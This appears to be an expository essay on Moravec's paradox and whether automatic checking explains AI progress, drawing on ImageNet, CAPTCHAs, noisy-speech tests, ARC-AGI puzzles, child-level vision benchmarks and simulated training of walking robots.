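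The network that won in 2012 soon became known as AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe how it worked. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, and training repeated the same cycle over and over:

1. The network takes in the colour values of a picture, 150,528 numbers in all, and turns them into 1,000 probabilities, one for each category.
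2. A program looks up the stored label and finds the probability that the network gave it.
3. The program calculates, for each adjustable number, whether a small increase would raise or lower that probability, and moves the number slightly in the helpful direction.

AlexNet did this for 128 pictures at a time and went through the whole training set about 90 times, which took five to six days. That required roughly 840,000 rounds of adjustment and 108 million comparisons with a label. A person making one comparison a second would need 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work.

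A label also gives the network much more information than being told only whether it was right or wrong. A label that picks out one of 1,000 categories provides log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. If the network guesses at random and learns only whether it was right, it gets about 0.011 bits on average, almost 900 times less, because the answer is nearly always "wrong".

Even so, 1.2 million labels at 10 bits each come to only 12 million bits, which is not much for setting 60 million numbers. Such a network can memorise its training pictures and then fail on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced the problem by also training on shifted, mirrored and recoloured versions of each picture, which keep the original label and so need no extra labelling by people. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers for each picture, so that no neuron can depend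 on particular others.

The design of the network helped too. A convolutional network applies each small filter across the whole picture, so a filter that learns to detect edges in one corner can detect them everywhere else. AlexNet's first layer learned filters for edges and patches of colour without the researchers programming them in.

### The fall in errors, and what counts as human level

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later winning scores, and Russakovsky and colleagues give those up to 2014:

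| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners, without a deep network | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, without a deep network | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training pictures |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The usual figure for human error is 5.1%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* says ResNet was the first to beat this, but *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had already reported an error of 4.94% in February 2015. The paper added that this did not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general.

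Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people, and the 5.1% is the error rate of the one who practised more. That person practised on 500 pictures before labelling 1,500, and GoogLeNet got 6.8% wrong on the same 1,500. The other person practised on only 100 and got 12.0% wrong on a smaller set. Both people labelled 204 of the pictures, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4% of these. Machines therefore reached human level in 2013, 2015 or 2017, depending on whether the comparison is with the less practised person, the more practised one, or an ideal combination of the two. These dates are rough because the samples differ.

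The better person and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistake. About 37% of the person's errors came from confusing similar animals, in a test with 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. People learn from books and dog shows how to tell one terrier from another, so the test partly measured a recent skill. GoogLeNet had more trouble with things that people see easily. About a fifth of its errors involved very small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and some involved toys, statues or sketches. The person made no mistakes of either kind. In 2014 people were still ahead on what is presumably the older part of the skill, although the average score did not show it.

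### Why 2012 and not 1988

People could tell whether a photograph showed a cat as quickly in 1988 as in 2012, so the ease of checking the answer cannot explain why the advance came when it did. Over those years, the supply of labelled pictures, the speed of computers and the methods for training networks all changed.

Earlier collections of labelled pictures were small. In 2010, a leading contest that predated ImageNet had 19,737 pictures in 20 categories. In 1988 there was no web to supply a million photographs and no online workforce to label them.

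But the labels had little effect by themselves. The winners of 2010 and 2011 had more than a million labelled pictures and still got over a quarter of the test wrong. In 2012 the runner-up had the same labelled training pictures and automatic grading as AlexNet, and its error was 26.2%. Like most earlier systems, it relied on features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges in each part of a picture, and learned only how to combine them. The ten-point gap between the two must therefore have come from AlexNet's network and the computing power to train it.

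Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games and do many small calculations at once. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates that the training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Each GPU could do up to 1.6 trillion operations a second. An ordinary processor of the time could do 0.2 trillion, so it would have needed well over a month.

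If one instruction counts as one operation, the same training would have taken about 41 years at 500 MIPS, the speed Moravec gives for a robotics program in 1998. At 1 MIPS, which was typical of AI programs until 1990, it would have taken about 20,000 years.

Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the delay was mostly due to hardware. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, but people only began to use GPUs for AI around the time of the breakthrough. This is largely right, but the old methods were less complete than it suggests. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* lists several techniques that were still missing, including good starting values for a network's adjustable numbers and effective ways to prevent memorisation.

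Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of another change, a different kind of neuron. In older networks, each neuron's output levelled off as its input grew. Their neurons output zero for a negative input and otherwise passed the input on unchanged. On a smaller set of pictures, a network with these neurons learned six times as fast. If AlexNet gained as much, this change sped up training nearly as much as replacing an ordinary processor with a GPU.

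The timing doesn't show how much each change contributed, because a large network needed all of them. But computing power had to increase the most. At full speed, the two GPUs were about three million times as fast as a 1 MIPS machine, so a researcher in 1988 could not have used ImageNet and the new techniques even if both had been available.

### Labels as human checks

A defender of the verification thesis can reply that labels are stored human checks, which a program can reuse in every round of training. In 1988 a person could check at a glance what a photograph showed, but nobody had stored a million of these checks as labels.

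ImageNet fits this reply well, since its workers checked whether each image matched its label. But AlexNet's competitors could use the same labels and did much worse. The labels also served as training examples, so the data explanation fits these results too.

Testing what automatic checking can do by itself would require an old perceptual skill that a program could grade exactly, without human labels, years before any machine mastered it. Website security happened to provide something close to this.

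### CAPTCHAs

In November 1999, people could vote in an online poll for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program to vote thousands of times, and students at MIT responded by writing their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Other programs were signing up for thousands of free email accounts a minute.

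Websites needed a quick test that people could pass and programs could not. In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, gave such tests a mathematical definition. The common kind, which shows a distorted word, works like this:

1. A program picks a word at random and draws a picture of it, *i*.
2. It picks a distortion at random, *t*, and applies it to make a new picture, *t(i)*.
3. It shows the visitor *t(i)* and asks for the word.
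4. It accepts the answer if it matches the original word and arrives in time.

The program that draws the distorted picture keeps a record of the word, so it can grade an answer by comparing two short strings of letters, without reading the picture. This automatic check worked perfectly even when no program could read the distorted text, so it avoids the circularity that arises with photographs of cats.

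The definition also requires the test's code to be public, with only the random choices secret. Anyone training a program to read such words could therefore generate as many examples as they liked, each with the correct answer. The task has all five of Wei's properties, since a program can award partial credit for each correct letter. Because training data is unlimited, the data explanation should also predict early success.

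Von Ahn and colleagues expected machines to pass such tests eventually. They wrote that most AI problems that people had stated precisely and publicised, such as chess, had been solved. This is close to verifier's law, which Wei stated 22 years later. They thought the tests would be useful either way, because websites could rely on them until somebody broke them, and breaking them would mean solving a problem in machine vision.

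The main steps were these:

- **1998:** The developers of a distorted-text test for the search engine AltaVista applied for a patent.
- **2002:** Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik described a program that passed the test then in use at Yahoo about 80% of the time.
- **2008:** Wikipedia's *CAPTCHA* still explained that other computers were unable to solve the tests. This shows what people commonly assumed, since a program had largely solved one of them six years before.
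- **2014:** Researchers at Google reported that a neural network could read the hardest category of the company's distorted text with 99.8% accuracy.
- **2026:** Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, described traditional CAPTCHAs as obsolete, because general-purpose AI models could read them.

Machines thus took about sixteen years to reach human accuracy on a task with exact, automatic and practically free grading. That figure overstates how long any one test lasted, because a website can switch to a new distortion once a program can read the old one. The most durable CAPTCHAs were therefore those designers had selected for being hard. A site also doesn't need a large gap between people and machines. If a program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts its success rate to 1%.

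Comparing distorted text with ordinary print is less open to this objection. A program can grade the reading of both in exactly the same way, and it can generate unlimited examples of each. Good programs could mostly read ordinary print by the end of the 1980s, but machines needed about 25 years longer to read the hardest distorted text. Differences in checking or in the possible supply of data can't account for that delay.

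The evolutionary explanation may help explain why distorted text was hard for AI. Reading is only a few thousand years old, but reading distorted text also requires picking out shapes from a cluttered background, which is a very old skill. A simpler explanation is that distortion multiplies the number of ways a letter can look, so a program needs a larger network and more computing power to recognise it. The dates fit this explanation better, because programs reached high accuracy on distorted text between AlexNet and the first networks to beat the human score on ImageNet, even though automatic grading had been available all along.

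### Voices in a noisy room

Similar tests exist for hearing. A program can mix a recorded sentence with other voices or noise, then grade the answer because it has the original words. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox*, call their version an auditory Turing test. It includes overlapping speakers, heavy background noise, echoes and words with stretched or altered sounds.

Their headline figure of 917 challenges comes from testing seven models on the same 131 recordings. The best model, the audio version of GPT-4o, got nine of the 131 right, or 6.9%. Versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, got between one and six right. Nine human volunteers averaged 52%, with individual scores from 30% to 83%.

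Noever and McKee's volunteers got almost half the answers wrong, which contradicts the paper's description, in one place, of human performance as near-perfect. The volunteers also took about seven minutes over 23 recordings, which casts some doubt on the paper's claim that people do these tasks effortlessly. People were clearly better than these models, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few listeners, and because people and models apparently heard different numbers of recordings.

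Noever and McKee also tried a known remedy for overlapping voices. When they first used a separate program to pull the voices apart, the speech recogniser did much better. Machines had beaten some spoken CAPTCHAs as early as 2008, and designers responded by adding more noise, which made the tests very hard for people. In one study that Noever and McKee cite, blind users passed a popular version only about 46% of the time.

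Chong's experiment from April 2026 is a different test of the same ability on newer models. A synthetic voice asked a common-sense question, and the model chose from five answers, so guessing would score 20%. These were the results:

| Model | Clean recording | Café noise | Two quieter recordings in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 75% | 50% | 48% |
| Voxtral Small | 73% | 31% | 40% |
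| GPT Audio Mini | 46% | 23% | 27% |

The best model lost about half its advantage over guessing when other voices were present. It got a quarter of the questions wrong on clean recordings, so some of its errors may have had nothing to do with noise. Chong did not test people, so the results show how much noise hurts these models but not how far they are from human level. The scores are far better than 6.9%, but they are not good evidence of progress since 2025, because multiple-choice questions are easier than transcribing exact words.

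### Is an automatic check enough?

An automatic check and unlimited examples were not enough for early progress on distorted text. Programs could grade the task perfectly years before anyone had the networks and processors to learn it well. Verifier's law can still hold as a claim about the order in which AI solves tasks. It would then predict that AI would learn to read distorted text before it learned to classify photographs. That is what happened, though perhaps only because telling a few dozen characters apart is easier than sorting pictures into 1,000 categories.

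A check also has no effect on training until somebody uses it. Chong tested models on pictures of words drawn with keyboard symbols. A program can generate one of these pictures in about a hundredth of a second and grade the answers perfectly, but the models read almost none of the words. Chong doubts this is a fundamental limit and expects training on such pictures would eventually solve the problem. Nobody had much reason to do that training, whereas Yahoo's test protected something people wanted.

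| | Objects in photographs | Distorted text | Speech in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old is the skill? | Sight is hundreds of millions of years old; naming dog breeds is recent | Reading is a few thousand years old; finding shapes in clutter is far older | Hearing is very old; understanding speech is much newer |
| Who or what can check it, and at what cost? | A person, at a glance; once people have labelled the pictures, a program, almost free | The program that drew the word, almost free | The program that mixed the recording, almost free |
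| How much training data existed? | Tens of thousands of labelled pictures in typical collections before ImageNet, then millions | Unlimited, since a program can generate it | Unlimited in principle, since a program can mix recordings |
| When did AI reach human level? | 2015 against the better of two people; 2013 or 2017 by other standards | About 80% on one test in 2002; human accuracy by 2014 | Not in the 2025 test; the 2026 test has no human score for comparison |

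## Puzzles and pictures that children find easy

Machines took years to learn to read distorted text, although a program could grade every answer. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet released a set of visual puzzles that a program could also grade exactly. People could solve them without training, but the winning program in the first contest, in 2020, solved only about a fifth of them. Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation have since made two harder versions. AI now scores above 95% on ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, and has reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, though only with a set-up adapted to the model.

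### One puzzle, step by step

A puzzle in either of the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. A simple made-up puzzle of this kind might go as follows:

1. The first example shows three grey shapes on a black background. In its partner grid, one shape has turned red. It is the leftmost shape and also the largest.
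2. The solver now has two possible rules, "the leftmost shape turns red" and "the largest shape turns red".
3. In the second example, the shape that turns red is the largest but sits on the right, which leaves only the second rule.
4. The solver takes the new grid, colours its largest shape red and submits the whole grid.
5. A program compares this grid with a stored answer. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

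Guessing is hopeless, because there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a grid of 10 by 10 cells with ten colours.

Even this puzzle takes some knowledge for granted. The solver has to see touching grey cells as one thing and compare the sizes of things. Psychologists use the term core knowledge for what infants seem to grasp before anyone teaches them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists the kinds its designers rely on:

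- objects that persist, move, collide and hide one another
- symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside
- gravity, momentum and bouncing
- things that pursue goals

The earlier puzzles also involve counting. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 avoid letters, numerals and conventions such as green for "go", which people have to learn.

A solver can also check a rule without the stored answer by writing the rule as a short program and running it on the example grids. If the program doesn't reproduce the example answers, the rule is wrong. The check isn't perfect, since both of the rules above pass when only the first example is used.

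ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games. The player sees 64 by 64 coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and an AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

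### How easy the puzzles are for people

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC-AGI-2 had a similar rule. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that at least two people had solved each puzzle. People take about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1, so few six-year-olds would find these puzzles easy.

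### The rise in scores

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the scores from May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 got 3.0% on the new puzzles and 53.0% on the old ones, and treats scores under 5% as noise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers September 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest contest. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

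| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Leading contest entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models | 0.5% |
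| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

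The March scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to total failure. A model that finished only the first level of every game, at the human pace, would have scored about 5% to 7%. By September, GPT-6 Astra with the adapted set-up used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

### What closed the gap

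One possible explanation is that models practised on generated puzzles. A program can grade the answers, so a developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, then train it on the reasoning that worked. The foundation thinks something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. The foundation gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each digit stood for, and the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta.

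This strongly suggests that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles in training. The original puzzles are public, so it doesn't show that Google generated new ones. The 2025 contest gives clearer evidence of what practice on generated puzzles can do. A team from the chip company NVIDIA won with a small model, using generated puzzles and further training during the test. The model scored 24%, far above o3's 3% but far below the scores of late 2026.

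Practice is a less obvious explanation for results on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation published only 25 games and deliberately made the secret ones different, though a developer could still generate similar games in private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That work could have included such practice, but the paper doesn't establish that it did.

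Better general models explain much of the rise. The standard set-up gives models no tools and no advice on strategy, yet the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. GPT-6 Astra also set records in software engineering and computer use and scored 98% on the hardest level of a mathematics test, results that practice on puzzle games alone would be unlikely to produce.

However, part of the early failure came from the test set-up. OpenAI noticed in July that the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. A similar change raised GPT-6 Astra's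 score on secret games from 62.7% to 99.9%. The low scores in spring therefore probably understated the models' reasoning ability.

The third candidate is more computation per puzzle. Some is clearly necessary. The foundation reports that, as of March 2026, language models that answered without first reasoning step by step still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. But ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort don't suggest that more is always needed:

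| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the adapted set-up, the effort setting made almost no difference to the score. The maximum setting was the cheapest in both set-ups, presumably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer turns. Even so, the 55 games cost $18,817, or about $340 each, roughly twenty times what the foundation paid a person to play one.

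Contest entries had to run on much less computing power. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Its agents wrote candidate rules as programs and tested them. One of the submissions used a model trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

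Checking rules by running them also worked on the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, compare its predictions with what had already happened, and use it to plan. The models had no further training. However, the public games are easier than the secret ones, and anyone designing such a system can study them. Gains from such systems can carry over poorly. The foundation reports that one hand-built set-up raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

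GPT-6 Astra developed its own compact notation for objects, rules and plans. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) welcomed this as the kind of explicit symbolic model he had long recommended. He still expected GPT-6 Astra to do best in verifiable domains and to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

The evidence suggests that scores rose on ARC-AGI-3 mainly because of better general models and better memory. On ARC-AGI-2, practice with generated puzzles probably helped too, but outsiders can't tell how much without knowing what the companies trained on.

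### Pictures instead of numbers

These models mostly received each ARC grid as text, with a symbol for every cell. So although the puzzles look like tests of vision, the models didn't have to find edges or separate an object from a cluttered background.

Presenting a puzzle as typed characters instead of a picture can make a large difference to how well a model does. In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models four puzzles in both forms. GPT-5 was often three to four times as successful with the characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with them on one puzzle, worse on another and about the same on two. Every model did better with the picture on a puzzle about equations made of matchsticks, where the typed version distorted the digits.

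VisGym has 17 tasks, such as steering through a maze, sliding blocks, rotating an object to match another, and moving a simulated robot arm. The model sees a picture, chooses an action and sees the result, for up to 20 or 30 steps. A program then checks whether the model succeeded. The best of twelve models, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 46.6% of the time on the easy settings and 26.0% on the hard ones. The main comparison does not include human players.

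Some of the failures were clearly errors in perception. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of pictures from five tasks, 100 pairs per task, and asked whether the two pictures in each pair looked exactly the same. On one task it wrongly answered yes for 80% of the pairs, and on another for 57%.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with children. Its 500 multiple-choice questions cover ten tasks, including following one line through a tangle, finding a hidden shape, and counting the legs of strange animals. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored 67.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.5. On the tasks that involve following lines and searching, GPT-5 scored only 48. Models also tended to answer from general knowledge, for example by treating a five-legged cat as a normal one.

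Three children are a very small sample, and some of what they did, such as reading a clock and finding numerals in order, is taught rather than an old skill. KidVis also reports that larger models didn't reliably see better. In one family, scores rose from 34.3 to 38.6 and then fell to 36.3 as the models grew. But GPT-5 scored 27 points more than GPT-4o, so newer models had improved a good deal, whatever the cause.

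Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Blind-Spots-Bench*, tested more recent models. In October 2025 students in a graduate course proposed questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. After cleaning, 235 remained, about 43 of them with a picture to interpret. An AI model graded the answers against written solutions and agreed with human graders on 96.6% of those in text. These are some of the scores on the picture questions:

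| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | GPT-5.5 | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% |

With so few questions, each score is uncertain by six or seven points, but the gains are larger than that. Some of the improvement may come from how the students chose the questions. A model that fails a question once may pass it on another day, and a newer model may fail different ones. GPT-5, which was already available that October, got 70.6% of the text-only questions right. Counting things in pictures remained hard. The best model got 57% of the counting questions right, and Santelmo and colleagues did not measure how well people do.

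Yadav, Yilmaz and Yang (2026) found the widest gap between people and models in *The Unwritten Benchmark*. They filmed hands writing with an inkless pen and asked people and models to name the word. Twenty adults got 81% of the letters right from silent video and 19% from the sound of the pen alone. GPT-4o and three other models got 5% to 9% from the silent video, although the prompt gave them the length of the word. Always answering *e* might do about as well, since *e* makes up roughly an eighth of the letters in ordinary English.

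Yadav and colleagues published these results in August 2026, but the models they tested were much older. The low scores don't show that the task is hard for machines in general. The paper suggests that a specialised program could track the fingertip or pen and learn to turn its path into letters. The comparisons on these four vision tests include no model newer than GPT-5.5. Scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would show how much of the gap remains.

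### Training on tasks that a program can grade

VisGym's tasks can also serve as training material, which makes them a more direct test of the verification thesis. For each task, Wang and colleagues wrote a solver, a program that finds a solution with the same actions the model can use. They then trained a small open model as follows:

1. The solver produced demonstrations of the easy version of each task.
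2. A program discarded demonstrations that failed, and any that started from the same position as a test case.
3. The model, with 7 billion adjustable numbers, learned to reproduce the rest.

The trained models beat all the leading general models, including far larger ones, on most tasks. Models could therefore learn vision tasks that the best systems had failed, at least in their easy versions. On seven tasks, the trained model and a newer model of similar size both solved about 60% of the easy cases, but the newer one solved nearly twice as many of the hard cases, even though both had learned from the same demonstrations.

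This is imitation learning, so it doesn't show that rewards from an automatic check would have been enough. The check only removed bad examples, and the examples came from programs that could already do the tasks. Researchers had no such programs for recognising cats.

One comparison favours the data explanation. A model had to turn and slide a matchstick onto a target without knowing how far each move would shift it. The first set of demonstrations used three random-sized moves towards the target. The second set used two small test moves to reveal the scale, then one accurate move. With the second set, the model's success rate rose from 32.9% to 70.0%. Both kinds of demonstration reached the target, so a program that checked only for success would have rated them equally.

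### Long failure and sudden success

ARC puzzles had exact grading from the start, so grading can't explain why success took until the mid-2020s. The verification thesis better explains why scores then rose so fast. Something else has to bring a model to its first successes, but once it solves a few puzzles, training can reinforce those successes, and generated puzzles let it practise without limit. The foundation similarly concludes that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback.

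According to the data explanation, ARC-AGI-1 was hard because it had only about a thousand public puzzles, each with its own rule. Generated puzzles removed that shortage. ARC-AGI-3 fits this explanation less well, because GPT-6 Astra mastered it within six months even though only 25 of its games were public. The explanation works only if OpenAI generated many more games, or if skills learned from other kinds of data carried over.

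VisGym's comparison of pictures with text is harder for the verification thesis to explain. GPT-5 did far better with text on most of the puzzles, and the same program grades both versions, so differences in checking can't account for the gap. The data explanation can account for it if models have had much more practice with text. The evolutionary explanation can too, since sight is far older than reading. Training one model with the same rewards on both versions would help to decide between these two explanations. If the gap closed quickly, lack of practice would be the more likely cause.

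If Moravec's explanation is right, AI should fail for a long time at anything that depends on core knowledge. But the explanation implies little about how fast the failure should end, so sudden success doesn't strictly contradict it. A defender could also fairly reply that the ARC models read numbers and never used the old skill of seeing. In that case, though, their earlier failures weren't evidence for Moravec's paradox either.

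A small experiment gives another reason to doubt that machines need something like an evolutionary inheritance. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network for an hour and a half using only the puzzles, with the test answers hidden and no pretraining on text or pictures. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. A network can therefore learn simple ideas about objects and shapes from about a thousand puzzles, at least when people have designed the puzzles around those ideas.

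Erdil's version of the evolutionary theory fits the collapse better. He expects AI to be slowest to master skills in which people differ little. People differ a great deal at ARC-AGI-3, where some games qualified even though most of the ten testers may have failed to finish them, so by his measure it was never a good example of a skill that evolution had perfected. The KidVis tasks are better candidates because children score close to the maximum on them, and models had not caught up with children in the published tests.

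A rival explanation for that difference is that people have put more effort into ARC. The 2024 ARC contest offered more than $1 million and attracted 1,430 teams. Tracing a line through a tangle is just as easy to grade, but it has had no comparable prize.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of ARC aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", which deliberately builds in Narayanan's selection effect. When AI masters one version, the foundation designs a harder one, so the newest version will always seem to confirm the paradox. The older versions are more informative because they stay fixed. AI has gone from failing ARC-AGI-2 to nearly solving it in eighteen months.

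| | ARC puzzles and games | Elementary vision tests |
|---|---|---|
| How old is the skill? | Knowledge of objects and space is very old; working out abstract rules is probably much newer | Sight is hundreds of millions of years old; clocks, numerals and handwriting are recent |
| Who or what can check it, and at what cost? | A program, exactly and almost free | A program, almost free, for KidVis, VisGym and the Unwritten Benchmark; an AI grader for Blind-Spots-Bench |
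| How much training data existed? | About a thousand public puzzles, and 25 public games for ARC-AGI-3; developers can generate more | Vast numbers of ordinary pictures, but few examples of these particular tasks until researchers generated them |
| When did AI reach human level? | ARC-AGI-3: September 2026, by actions per level with the adapted set-up. ARC-AGI-2: above 95% by November 2026 | Not in the KidVis or Unwritten Benchmark results; the other two tests lack a human score for comparison |

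## Walking robots

Walking is a clearer example of an old skill than most of the vision tests. Vertebrates have walked on land for more than 350 million years, and Moravec put locomotion among the last human skills that computers would match. For a long time robots seemed to confirm his prediction. In 2015 humanoids still fell over constantly, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). Ten years later Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid, could breakdance.

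Much of the change came from neural networks that learned to walk by trial and error in a simulator, a program that imitates the physical world closely enough to train a robot's controller.

### Walking by hand-written rules

Engineers could already make robots walk without machine learning. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method, which split the problem into parts. One program treated the robot as a single heavy point on a weightless leg and calculated where the next foot should land. A second planned the foot's path, and a third drove the motors to follow it. These simplifications made robots slow and stiff, and skilled engineers spent months on each new robot, and sometimes on each new manoeuvre.

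Reinforcement learning on a real robot typically takes weeks or months for complex skills, and long trial and error can damage the machine. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk by having it practise in the real world. Because of the risk of damage, they needed a method that could learn from few attempts.

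### Thousands of robots on one chip

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, on a single GPU. Their method works like this:

1. The simulator places 4,096 copies of the robot on a patchwork of flat ground, slopes, stairs and obstacles. It gives each copy a random speed and direction to follow.
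2. Fifty times a second, one shared network reads each robot's speed, tilt and joint positions, along with 108 measurements of the ground around it. The network outputs a target position for every joint.
3. The simulator uses the laws of mechanics to calculate how each robot moves.
4. A formula scores the movement.
5. After 24 of these steps, training adjusts the network so that actions that scored well become more likely.
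6. Any robot whose body hits the ground starts again, as does any robot that has been walking for 20 seconds.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat 1,500 times, which takes less than 20 minutes. Each robot practises walking for 12 minutes of simulated time (24 × 1,500 ÷ 50 = 720 seconds), so the 4,096 robots together practise for 34 days.

An untrained robot always fails on steep stairs, so its scores there are of little use for training. Rudin and colleagues therefore start every robot on easy ground. A robot that walks beyond the edge of its patch moves to a harder one, and a robot that covers less than half the required distance moves to an easier one. Step height increases from 5 to 20 centimetres as the patches get harder.

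### A formula for good walking

The full scoring formula has nine terms. This simplified version shows how they work together:

score per second = exp(−(*v\** − *v*)² / 0.25) − 0.2*E* − 0.2*J*

Here *v\** is the robot's target speed and *v* is its actual speed, both in metres per second. The first term has the same form as in Rudin and colleagues' formula, and equals 1 when the speeds match and 0.37 when they differ by half a metre per second. *E* is effort and *J* is jerkiness, both on a made-up scale from 0 to 1. The weights of 0.2 are also made up. A fall ends the attempt and subtracts one point, as in Hwangbo and colleagues' experiments.

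Suppose two robots have ten seconds to walk at 1 metre per second:

| | Steady trot | Violent lunging |
|---|---|---|
| Actual speed | 0.8 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Speed term | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Effort and jerkiness | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Score per second | 0.85 − 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.77 | 1.00 − 0.16 − 0.18 = 0.66 |
| Fall | None | After 4 seconds |
| Total | 7.7 | 4 × 0.66 − 1 = 1.6 |

The trot wins although it is too slow. It would have won even if the lunging robot had not fallen, since lunging for ten seconds scores 6.6.

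The weights must be chosen carefully. If both rise from 0.2 to 3, the trot scores −0.35 per second, while a robot that stands still and makes no effort scores 0.02. Training would then teach the robot to stand still. Hwangbo and colleagues describe this problem and the opposite one, in which weak penalties produce unnatural movement. They solved it by starting the penalties at 30% of full strength and raising them gradually, so that the robot learned first to walk and then to walk smoothly.

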